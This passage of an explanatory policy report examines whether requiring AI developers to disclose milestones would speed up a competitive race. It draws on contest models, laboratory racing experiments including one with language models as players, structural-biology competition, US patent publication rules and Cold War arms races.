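Together, these results suggest that companies volunteer news that discourages rivals and hide news that would encourage them. A disclosure law would mostly reveal the news that companies now hide. It could therefore intensify a race even if voluntary announcements have not done so.

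Companies might also misrepresent how strong they are. According to *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information*, weak contestants prefer to appear strong, and strong ones prefer to appear weak. If AI developers behaved this way, trailing companies would exaggerate their progress and leaders would understate it, so the gap would look smaller than it is. In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when the visible gap is small.

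### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Developers also have to decide whether to share evidence that their systems are dangerous. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, examines two competing labs, each with a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

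The model has two main results. First, labs that fear losing their place in the race set their risk threshold for acting too high, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. Second, a lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can destroy trust in the evidence the labs share.

A warning is weaker evidence when the lab selects which results to publish. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a danger is real. A test gives an alarming result 80 percent of the time if the danger is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. If the lab runs one test and always publishes it, an alarming result should raise the rival's estimate to 50 percent. If the rival knows that the lab ran five independent tests and would publish only an alarming one, the same result should raise the estimate to just 27 percent.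 Five tests have a 67 percent chance of producing at least one alarming result even if there is no danger.

A duty to publish every test would solve this problem, but the lab would still choose which tests to run. The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence themselves. Those rivals presumably have similar models, and they may also have the most to gain from racing ahead.

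Even a warning that everyone believes might not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that makes competitors think a catastrophe would be worse than they had assumed. When the winner takes nearly everything, the warning hardly changes the pressure to deploy first. Competitors that trust themselves more than they trust their rivals may even speed up, since they have more reason to stop a rival from winning. In this model, a warning slows the race only if it leads to different payoffs, such as through liability for harm or an agreement to share the winner's profits.

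### What a legal duty changes

A legal duty to disclose prevents a developer from staying silent once it has reached a milestone, but the developer may still decide when the milestone counts as reached. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI both set the goal of an "automated research intern" and announced that it had met it. Under a law with an equally loose definition, a leader could put off the evaluation that would confirm its success so that rivals would relax, while a laggard could rely on its first favorable result to impress investors.

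Bimpikis and colleagues avoid this problem in their main model by assuming that the designer sees progress and can prove it to competitors. The Netflix Prize came close to meeting this assumption. Netflix offered $1 million for a 10 percent improvement on its film recommendation algorithm, with annual prizes for progress and a public leaderboard that teams could update at any time. Progress was measured objectively, but teams still chose when to report it, and most waited until close to the annual deadline, which in effect created a silent period.

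Timing also matters for Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibria, because a company that can delay recognizing a milestone can hide a breakaway for longer. Delay is harder when the milestone is a computing threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, than when it depends on a judgment about how much research AI performs, but crossing a computing threshold also reveals less about capability.

Forcing competitors to disclose can also lower their effort. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (2021) compares agents who must disclose every innovation with agents who may discard or hide some, and finds that the freedom to withhold raises effort. However, all agents in its model adopt whatever anyone discloses, so the result applies to sharing methods, not to status notices.

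### What more effort means for safety

These models imply that more effort means less safety only if the extra effort goes into capabilities and either draws on safety budgets or leaves less time for safety research. One also has to assume that less effort makes the world safer. In most of the two-stage models, a discouraged competitor stops work and has no further effect. A discouraged AI company still has its existing AI systems and may release them with less testing, much as Kim and Poggi's laggard rushes out a product. If the company leaves the race, the leader gains time that it could spend on safety, but nothing in these models makes it do so. In *To Fight or to Give Up?*, which models rivals who always see each other's position, effort is high when they are tied and collapses once one leads, but the lower effort only slows the contest.

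Models in which companies choose when to launch are more relevant to safety. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that test a project of uncertain quality, where only the first to invest can profit. A flawed project eventually fails a test, so a firm becomes more confident the longer it goes without a failure. Waiting is therefore useful, but a rival may invest first.

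Suppose a project has a 50 percent chance of being sound, investing is profitable only if a firm is at least 80 percent confident that it is, and a flawed project fails each firm's tests about once a year. If two firms must publish their failures, they reach 80 percent confidence after about eight months without a failure, and invest. Four firms reach it after about four months. Publishing failures helps the firms learn faster, but because they compete, they use this only to invest sooner, not to be more confident when they invest. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that rules promoting disclosure by all firms can backfire when competition is severe. They suggest that regulators weaken the winner-takes-all prize before promoting transparency.

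*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI under safety risk. The firms care about failure only because it costs them money. An advantage to being first can make them deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But they can also wait too long, because each wants to learn from the other's experience. News that a rival is almost ready to deploy could therefore prompt a firm to rush or to hold back, depending on whether it gains more from being first or from seeing what goes wrong.

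## Laboratory experiments on racing and risk

Economic experiments put people in simplified races for real money to test whether they respond to news about a rival as the models assume. One recent experiment offers a choice between speed and safety, but it shows every player their rival's progress. Others vary what players know about their rivals but don't let them trade safety for speed. Neither kind directly tests whether disclosure makes competitors less careful.

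### A race with a safe and an unsafe option

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

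The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6.

Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race, but only if they won or tied. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything.

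The rules make it hard for players to keep choosing Safe. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect only about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. The model by Armstrong and colleagues has the same winner-takes-all jump. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, there is hardly a dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

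Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. The first was that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The second was that the risk players took in a separate gambling task would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

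The researchers then added the 10 percent version, in which players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is only just significant in a simple comparison, and it disappears in regressions that control for players' characteristics. These players were also recruited later and from a different mix of countries. About 69 percent were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups.

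### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The data supported neither prediction, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient for this effect is 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is level with the rival. If such a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a rival's Unsafe move raises that to about 65 percent.

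The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the same regression, the effect of being ahead or behind depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients gives the following effects for a player who is one step ahead:

| Previous round | Coefficient for a one-step lead | Chance of choosing Unsafe, if it would be 50% when level |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
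| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

Falling behind is clearly associated with more Unsafe play only when both players have just chosen Safe, and even that result is fragile. It is barely significant (p = 0.048) when the regression controls for each player's first move, and not significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) when it doesn't. After choosing Unsafe, players are more likely to choose it again if they are ahead. In simpler regressions, which assume that a lead always has the same effect, players who are ahead choose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is not significant.

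Despite the reversal, falling behind could still make players take more risks. Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders include many people who would have chosen Unsafe anyway, which could hide the effect of being behind. Researchers would have to put players ahead or behind at random to separate the effect of position from players' existing willingness to choose Unsafe.

Even the estimated response to a rival's move depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the type of regression they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless overall than others. In that regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe move fell to 0.282 and was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor was the player's own previous move, with a negative coefficient, so players tended to switch after choosing Unsafe. The smaller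 estimate for a rival's move may be too low, because one reason a pair becomes reckless is that its members copy each other. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations shows the causal effect of one move on the next.

The experiment therefore offers moderate support for the idea that people match a rival's risky conduct, and weak support for the idea that being behind makes them reckless. Matching can work in favor of disclosure as well as against it, because a player who sees a rival choose Safe is more likely to choose Safe too. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency and monitoring to reduce the pressure to copy unsafe behavior.

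In this game, a player can work out a rival's conduct from its position. For example, a rival who has moved seven steps in six rounds must have chosen Unsafe exactly twice. A milestone notice would show conduct less clearly. If a company announced that AI now does most of its research, others could not tell from the announcement whether it got there by skipping tests, hiring better researchers or buying more chips.

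The experiment also cannot show the effect of disclosure, because every player saw the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk, and there was no comparison group without this information. The risk also differs from the one that worries people about AI, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without ending up worse off, whereas a losing AI company would still suffer in a catastrophe.

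### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven language models play the same game, each against itself. Both researchers from the human experiment worked on this study. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but most were small and cheap.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
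| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People's play varied much more than any single model's. When Pham and colleagues compared the games with 11 common patterns of play, they found human games in every pattern, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the patterns.

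The rival's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, while the maximum risk best predicted what two of the Gemini models did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People barely responded to the difference between 60 and 90 percent.

The effect of position is hard to interpret in races with three to five players, as it is in the human data. Without any special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was first or tied for first. When the prompt described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when first (63 percent). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arises because players who often choose Unsafe move into the lead, not because leading encourages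 them to choose it.

Changing the executive's description from the most cautious type to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relationship with how often they chose Unsafe.

It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models would probably do better. Even so, the differences between models are a reason not to substitute them for people in tests of a disclosure rule, because the result could depend on which model the researchers chose.

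### What happens when people see their rivals' results

Several experiments vary what competitors know about each other, but they measure effort, not safety. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), 96 students competed in pairs in contests of ten periods each. In each period, a student could pay $1 for a randomly generated innovation, and whoever had the best innovation at the end won $10. Each student played eight contests knowing only their own results and eight in which a leaderboard also showed the best score so far.

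The leaderboard reduced effort. Pairs bought an average of 7.5 innovations with it and 8.5 without it, and the winning innovation was also worse with it. In a second experiment, with 172 students in groups of four and a $30 prize, the leaderboard lowered the average from 18.8 to 14.9.

Much of the reduction came from leaders who learned they were ahead. In the sixth period, leaders with scores of 15 or below bought another innovation 42 percent of the time if they did not know they were leading, and 21 percent if they did. Followers who could see the leaderboard kept trying more often than leaders, even when the score to beat was high. In the groups of four, followers who were more prone to the sunk cost fallacy bought more innovations, which suggests that some people keep racing because they have already spent so much.

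These contests had a fixed deadline. Hudja and colleagues calculate that in a long enough contest, a leaderboard should increase effort instead. AI development has no deadline, so their experimental result may not apply to it.

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) also found that people tried harder when they could not see their rivals' results. The 56 participants could take $6 or draw a chip from a bag for a chance at a $40 prize. There was a 20 percent chance that the bag held no winning chips, just as a research goal might be impossible. Each contest had two periods, and the researchers varied whether players learned their rival's first result and whether successful players shared the prize.

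When results are private, players aren't discouraged by seeing a rival fail, as in Bimpikis and colleagues' model. Deck and Kimbrough found that private results led to more effort under both ways of awarding the prize, although Halac and colleagues had predicted from their model that public results would do better in some of these contests.

A field experiment by Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, suggests the opposite. They set up 44 prediction contests on the website Kaggle, each with five invited students, and gave half of them a public leaderboard. The contests lasted ten days, and the most accurate prediction won a $50 gift card. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 for those without, and their best scores were higher.

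That difference is very large, but it may have little to do with rivals. Lemus and Marshall write that the contests without a leaderboard gave players no feedback, so the students may not have known how well their own predictions were doing, in which case they would have had little reason to try again. AI developers already know their own results, and a disclosure law would tell them only about their rivals.

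The researchers also used data from 57 large Kaggle contests to build a model in which players always see their own scores. In that model, removing the leaderboard reduces submissions by about 21 percent, but in about a fifth of the contests the best score is higher without a leaderboard. Public scores encourage more submissions when an attempt is expensive relative to the prize and when the strongest players' results vary a lot, because the lead then changes more often. Frontier AI development is expensive, but whether it is expensive relative to the prize depends on how much companies expect to earn.

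| Experiment | Players could see | Effect of showing rivals' results |
|---|---|---|
| Hudja and colleagues, groups of two | Own score, or also the best score | Attempts fell from 8.5 to 7.5 |
| Hudja and colleagues, groups of four | Own score, or also the best score | Attempts fell from 18.8 to 14.9 |
| Deck and Kimbrough | Own results, or also the rival's | Less effort |
| Lemus and Marshall, student contests | No feedback, or a full leaderboard | Submissions rose from about 8 to 39 |

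Hudja and colleagues report that two other experiments, by Ludwig and Lünser and by Kuhnen and Tymula, found that feedback affected the timing of people's effort but not the total amount. Together, these results do not support a general rule that people race harder when they can see their rivals. In the two laboratory experiments that left players' knowledge of their own results unchanged, players raced less hard when they could see their rivals.

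However, less effort is not necessarily safer, and players in these contests had no safety checks to skip. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win.

### Laboratory patent races

In laboratory patent races, players invest over many rounds to reach a finishing line, so researchers can study how the distance between rivals affects investment. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) tested a well-known model of patent races by Christopher Harris and John Vickers and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers, except when the followers were far behind. A widening gap did not turn the race into a near-monopoly for the leader. Tied players invested more toward the end, but this may have reflected a general tendency to invest more as the race went on.

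A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found a clearer pattern. Players invested most when tied, less when leading and least when behind. They also invested more after a round in which they gained knowledge from their rival, which suggests that leaked methods could speed up a race even if players learned nothing new about their position in it.

The experiments give conflicting results on whether leaders or followers try harder, perhaps because catching up is easier in some than in others. In Hudja and colleagues' contests, a follower could take the lead with one lucky purchase. In a patent race, a follower has to catch up over several rounds while the leader keeps moving. If AI works more like a patent race, news of a large gap would probably discourage the trailing company, and news of a tie would be more likely to make the companies speed up. But players in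 the later experiment always had complete information, so it cannot show whether tied rivals would have invested less if they had not known they were tied.

### An experiment that would test disclosure

Researchers could test disclosure by keeping Fernández Domingos and Han's game and changing what players see. They would assign pairs at random to one of three versions, with the same risk and prizes in each:

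- **Visible.** Each player sees the rival's position after every round.
- **Hidden.** Players see only their own position until the game ends.
- **Delayed.** Players see where the rival was three rounds earlier.

Players choosing Unsafe more often in the visible version than in the hidden one would support the claim that disclosure makes competitors less careful, while fewer Unsafe choices would support the view that openness helps rivals restrain each other. The delayed version would test Fudenberg and Koh's prediction that mutual restraint is harder to maintain when a rival can get ahead unnoticed.

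In the original game, each round's payments reveal the rival's move, since a player who chooses Unsafe earns 2.4 points against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Researchers would therefore have to withhold the payments until the end in the hidden and delayed versions. They should also add randomness to each player's progress, so that a rival's position no longer reveals how often the rival chose Unsafe. A fourth version could then show the rival's moves but not its position, to test whether people respond differently to information about conduct than to information about capability.

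Giving some players a random head start would show whether falling behind causes risk-taking. It would also show whether disclosure affects close rivals differently from distant ones, a distinction that matters in most of the formal models. In the version where positions are hidden, players could guess their rival's position before each round, which would show whether disclosure was more likely to alarm or reassure them.

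Researchers could mimic a disclosure law more closely by announcing only when a player passed a milestone, such as six steps. Without luck or head starts, a player who always chose Unsafe would reach it in the fourth round, and one who always chose Safe would reach it in the sixth. Researchers could also make a winner's setback wipe out both players' earnings, so that losing the race would no longer protect a player from the danger.

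The experiment would need more pairs than the original, which had between 49 and 70 at each risk level. Suppose disclosure changed the rate of Unsafe choices by eight percentage points, about the difference between the 10 percent version and the other two. If choices varied as much as Fernández Domingos and Han found, researchers would need between 72 and 144 pairs in each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two of them. The exact number would depend on how similarly partners behaved.

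The experiment could test whether seeing a rival's position is enough, by itself, to make people give up safety for speed. It could not show how much a disclosure law would change an actual developer's behavior, because the participants were playing alone for £2, while AI companies have investors, boards and safety teams. If seeing a rival's position had no effect even in a game with such a strong incentive to cheat, the case against disclosure would have to rely more on pressures that the game leaves out, such as investors who demand a response to a rival's announcement.

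## Evidence from earlier races

The laboratory experiments put little money at stake. Scientists racing to publish can lose credit for years of work, and governments racing to build weapons have risked far more, so these races may be a better guide to how AI companies would behave. Economists have measured how competition affects the care scientists take, and how inventors responded when a US law made patent applications public sooner. The evidence from weapons and spaceflight is weaker because it consists mainly of historical cases that researchers chose to illustrate a theory.

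None of these fields had a rule quite like mandatory public disclosure of AI milestones. Protein scientists competed without seeing each other's progress, patent applicants had to publish their methods, and governments mostly announced what served their interests.

### Scientists who cannot see their rivals

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers use. A team grows crystals of a protein, exposes them to X-rays and builds a model that fits the resulting pattern. Better crystals give sharper data, and spending more time adjusting the model improves the fit, but the first team to publish gets more of the credit.

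*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines whether this competition lowers the quality of the science. Rivals in the field keep their projects secret and usually learn of each other's progress only when someone publishes. The results therefore show the effects of competition under secrecy and are only indirect evidence about disclosure.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist chooses how long to work before publishing. Suppose a second-place paper earns half the credit of a first-place one, and another month of work would raise quality by 5 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the extra month raises the chance of losing the race from 40 to 45 percent, but not if it raises that chance to 52 percent.

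A protein's importance raises the rewards for publishing now and for waiting by the same proportion. A scientist without rivals would therefore spend as long on an important protein as on a less important one. But important proteins attract more teams, so the model implies that scientists rush their most important work.

Hill and Stein test this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required scientists to deposit their structures there. The archive's records let Hill and Stein measure four things:

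- Potential is how often they would expect other papers to cite a structure in its first three years. They predict this from facts that scientists know beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.
- Competition means that a second team had already deposited the same protein when the first team's version became public.
- Speed is the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the finished structure. It leaves out the time a team spends growing crystals.
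- Quality combines three technical scores, which cover the sharpness of the data, how well the model fits data that the team set aside, and how many of its angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists cannot inflate them.

Hill and Stein compare proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins are 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, compared with a base rate of about 6 percent. Teams finish work on them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of that work is 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap is still about 0.5 standard deviations among projects by the same lead scientist, so careless scientists choosing popular topics cannot explain most of it.

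Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduces the quality gap by only about 10 percent, but size does not capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein also look at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many kinds of proteins as possible. These groups have less reason to worry about being first, and they publish papers on only a fifth of their structures.

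| | Competing scientists | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Structures in a race | 8% | 3% |
| Extra time on a high-potential protein, compared with a low-potential one | −2.5 months | +1.8 months |
| Difference in quality, in standard deviations | −0.65 | −0.26 |

If important structures were lower in quality only because they were more difficult, both groups should have been affected equally. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the groups, about four months and 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the genomics groups probably compete a little too.

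They also compare human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but they are no more complex. They are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, scientists spend about two months less working on them, and the quality of the work is 0.2 standard deviations lower. Taken literally, these figures imply that going from no chance of a race to a certain race would lower quality by seven standard deviations, which is implausible. The archive probably misses much of the competition that scientists feel, since it records only races that both teams nearly finished.

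Scientists rush even though the penalty for losing is moderate. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that teams that lose a race are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, although their work gets less attention. Competitors can therefore cut corners even without the winner-takes-all prize that the original model by Armstrong and colleagues assumes.

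### Telling scientists about a rival

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that comes closer to testing disclosure. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some, chosen at random, that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10 percent, and told the others it was above 90 percent.

Scientists who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks before submitting the paper, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing code. The reductions were larger, between 5 and 10 percent, for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Hill and Stein extended the survey to other sciences and received 8,237 responses. In every field, scientists who expected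 a rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks.

Random assignment means that the news of a rival caused these differences, at least in what scientists said they would do. Planned time fell by about a third, which supports the claim that competitors speed up when they learn of a rival. Planned checks hardly changed, so the experiment gives weaker support to the claim that competitors drop precautions to speed up. However, scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, and a check done in half the time may catch less.

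The survey also changed beliefs much more than an AI milestone notice would, because its participants learned whether a rival was likely to exist. The leading AI developers already know who their rivals are, so a notice would only refine their estimates of those rivals' progress.

Secrecy may also make scientists race against rivals who do not exist. In another question, participants put the chance that someone else was doing very similar work at 57 percent for a project aimed at a medium-impact journal and 72 percent for one aimed at a high-impact journal. In the archive, only a little over 10 percent of even the highest-potential structures were in races. The participants' estimates and the archive's rate measure different things, and the archive misses teams that gave up early. Still, some of these scientists would probably slow down if they could see what others were working on.

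Structural biology had something like milestone notices in its early days. According to Hill and Stein, a team would announce that it had crystallized a protein, often in a published paper, and other scientists would usually leave that team to solve the structure. In their model, a team protected from competition in this way takes the ideal amount of time because it no longer fears losing the race. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer, and scientists turned to secrecy.

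Under this custom, disclosing status encouraged careful work because rivals agreed to leave the leader alone after an announcement, which ended the race. A law requiring AI developers to disclose milestones would produce the announcements but not that agreement.

### Publishing patent applications early

Until 2000, inventors in the United States could keep a patent application secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle the flow of new inventions.

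The law most affected the inventions rivals were likely to care about. *Forced Out of the Closet* found that major inventions take longer to get through the patent office, so the law's 18-month rule would bring their publication forward the most.

*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) studies the law's effects by comparing 316,563 US patents with European applications for the same inventions. The European Patent Office already published applications after 18 months, so the law changed the publication timing of only the US filing in each pair. Because both filings cover the same invention, differences in quality between inventions cannot explain a change in one filing relative to the other.

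Some of the results come from this comparison, and others from weaker ones:

| Outcome | Change after the law | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Citations from later patents within ten years | +14.7% | European twins |
| Time until later patents cite the invention | −25% to −29% | European twins |
| Overlap with moderately similar later patents | +12% | European twins |
| Overlap with the most similar later patents | −2.1% | European twins |
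| Applications that inventors abandon | Up to −5.2% | Earlier US trend |
| Research spending by firms whose publication dates moved forward 16 months more than others' | +4% | Firms that the law affected less |

The two rows on overlap suggest that inventors used the newly public information to borrow more from related work and to produce fewer near copies of each other's inventions. They also abandoned fewer applications, which Hegde and colleagues attribute to better information. An inventor who can see what others have filed is less likely to apply for a patent that the office will refuse.

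Disclosure therefore seems to have reduced duplication without driving inventors out. Research spending rose, at least among the publicly listed firms in the 2023 version of Hegde and colleagues' paper. This estimate is less reliable than those based on European twins, because firms in fields with slow patent approvals may have differed in other ways during the dot-com crash. But it does not support the laureates' fear that publication would stifle invention.

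The effect on quality is less clear. After the law, inventors renewed a smaller share of their patents, and their patents drew on a narrower range of earlier technologies. Hegde and colleagues interpret both trends as a sign that inventors were taking smaller steps, because better access to others' work makes minor improvements easier. Inventors may also have been rushing, which could explain the same trends. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, scholars have long worried that rewarding the first person to file leads inventors to race to the patent office and do less to refine their work. The patent data do not include how long each invention took, so they cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

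Innovation rose at firms whose rivals had to reveal more, and fell at firms whose own work the law exposed to competitors. If AI followed the same pattern, mandatory disclosure of methods would help followers and weaken the leader's incentive to invest, which would narrow the gap between them. In the models of a one-time race, close races are often the most dangerous.

Some legal scholars doubt that rivals learn much from patents. According to the Cato Institute, they argue that applicants write patents to hide key information, and that many inventors avoid reading them because knowing about a patent increases the legal risk of infringing it. However, Hegde and colleagues found larger effects where information had been harder to get. For inventions with an equivalent patent application in Japan, where the patent office publishes in Japanese, the time until the first citation fell by 37 percent,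 compared with 20 percent for those with a European equivalent. The effects were also larger in fields where more inventors chose to keep applications secret, which the law allowed if they gave up foreign protection. Frontier AI is also secretive, so mandatory disclosure of methods could spread a good deal of knowledge.

Patent publication also affected people other than rivals. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that, after the law took effect, inventors in the biomedical industry licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner. The business school IESE describes research finding that predictable publication dates under the same law attracted short-term investors, particularly to innovative and complex companies, and put new pressure on those companies' boards. Scheduled AI disclosures could likewise give investors a date to trade on and managers a reason to reach the next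 milestone before that date.

These findings concern the disclosure of methods, so they are weak evidence about a notice that reveals only a developer's status. Firms may have spent more on research because they learned something useful, not because they felt more threatened. The 1999 law also protects inventors who publish, because those who eventually get a patent can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention after publication. An AI company that had to publish its methods without such protection would lose more, and might try harder to hide them.

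### Rushed trials and unreported failures

Drug trials are a closer comparison to AI safety, since both involve testing whether a product is dangerous before releasing it. Hill and Stein cite AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine trial, in which the company accidentally gave some volunteers half doses. They think the mistake probably came from extreme time pressure. Some scientists said the mistake weakened their confidence in the results, and correcting it would have meant starting again with new volunteers.

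One trial cannot show whether news about rivals made the company hurry. The pandemic was killing people every day, which was reason enough to hurry regardless of what other vaccine makers were doing.

What companies disclose may matter as much as whether they disclose. A company might rush if it learns that a rival's product works, but learning that the product failed could save it from repeating the mistake. Hill and Stein cite research by Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu on how researchers duplicate each other's work when they keep dead ends secret. For AI, this suggests that a duty to report failed safeguards might be more useful and less provocative than a duty to report new capabilities, because a rival would learn which protections not to rely on without learning that it had fallen behind.

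### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four Cold War cases to illustrate their model, in which public information lowers the risk in a lopsided race and raises it in a close one.

| Case | Information | Gap with the leader | Level of risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race for long-range missiles | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
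| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |
| South Africa's nuclear program | Private | Small | Low |

Four hand-picked examples cannot test the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues also do not measure safety in any of them, so "risk" mostly means how hard a country competed.

**The missile gap.** In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Soviet leaders hoped the United States would accept that it was behind and give way on foreign policy. But the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with about 40 of its own.

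Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy fed the build-up, and that the United States might have held back if Soviet leaders had proved their claims. But those claims were false, so Soviet leaders could not have proved them. A reliable count showing how few missiles the Soviet Union had could have reassured the United States instead. The case therefore supports verified disclosure and shows the danger of boasts that nobody can check.

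The reliable count did not stop the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it built at least 96 percent of them after learning it was ahead. It may have ordered many of them before 1961, but a mistaken belief about the gap cannot fully explain the buildup.

The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 is probably the best historical example of disclosure speeding up a race. Each country knew that the other had a satellite program, but the United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority. After the launch, he made Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project, more urgent. A first attempt failed in December, and the United States put a satellite into orbit on a different rocket in January 1958.

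The Sputnik launch matches the first three steps of the argument against disclosure: it revealed something the United States had not known, changed how the country saw its position, and made it speed up. It did so without revealing how the Soviet rocket worked. It is harder to say whether the United States also took less care. The failed American launch in December 1957 suggests haste, but it threatened nobody outside the program.

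The missile gap and Sputnik overlap too much to count as separate cases. They involved the same two countries in the same month, and the rocket that launched Sputnik was a version of a Soviet long-range missile. Emery-Xu and colleagues class the gap between the two countries as large in one case and small in the other, yet the United States responded to both by racing. Its response to Sputnik also casts doubt on whether proof of a Soviet missile lead would have persuaded it to give up.

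**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries such as Argentina and Brazil have not raced for nuclear weapons because everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are. But members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also receive civilian nuclear technology, and they risk a strong international response if they try to build a bomb. Either could explain their restraint even if public information had no effect. North Korea was also far behind and built weapons anyway, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute to its greater hostility. Without an independent measure of hostility, their model can fit both restraint and racing by countries that are far behind.

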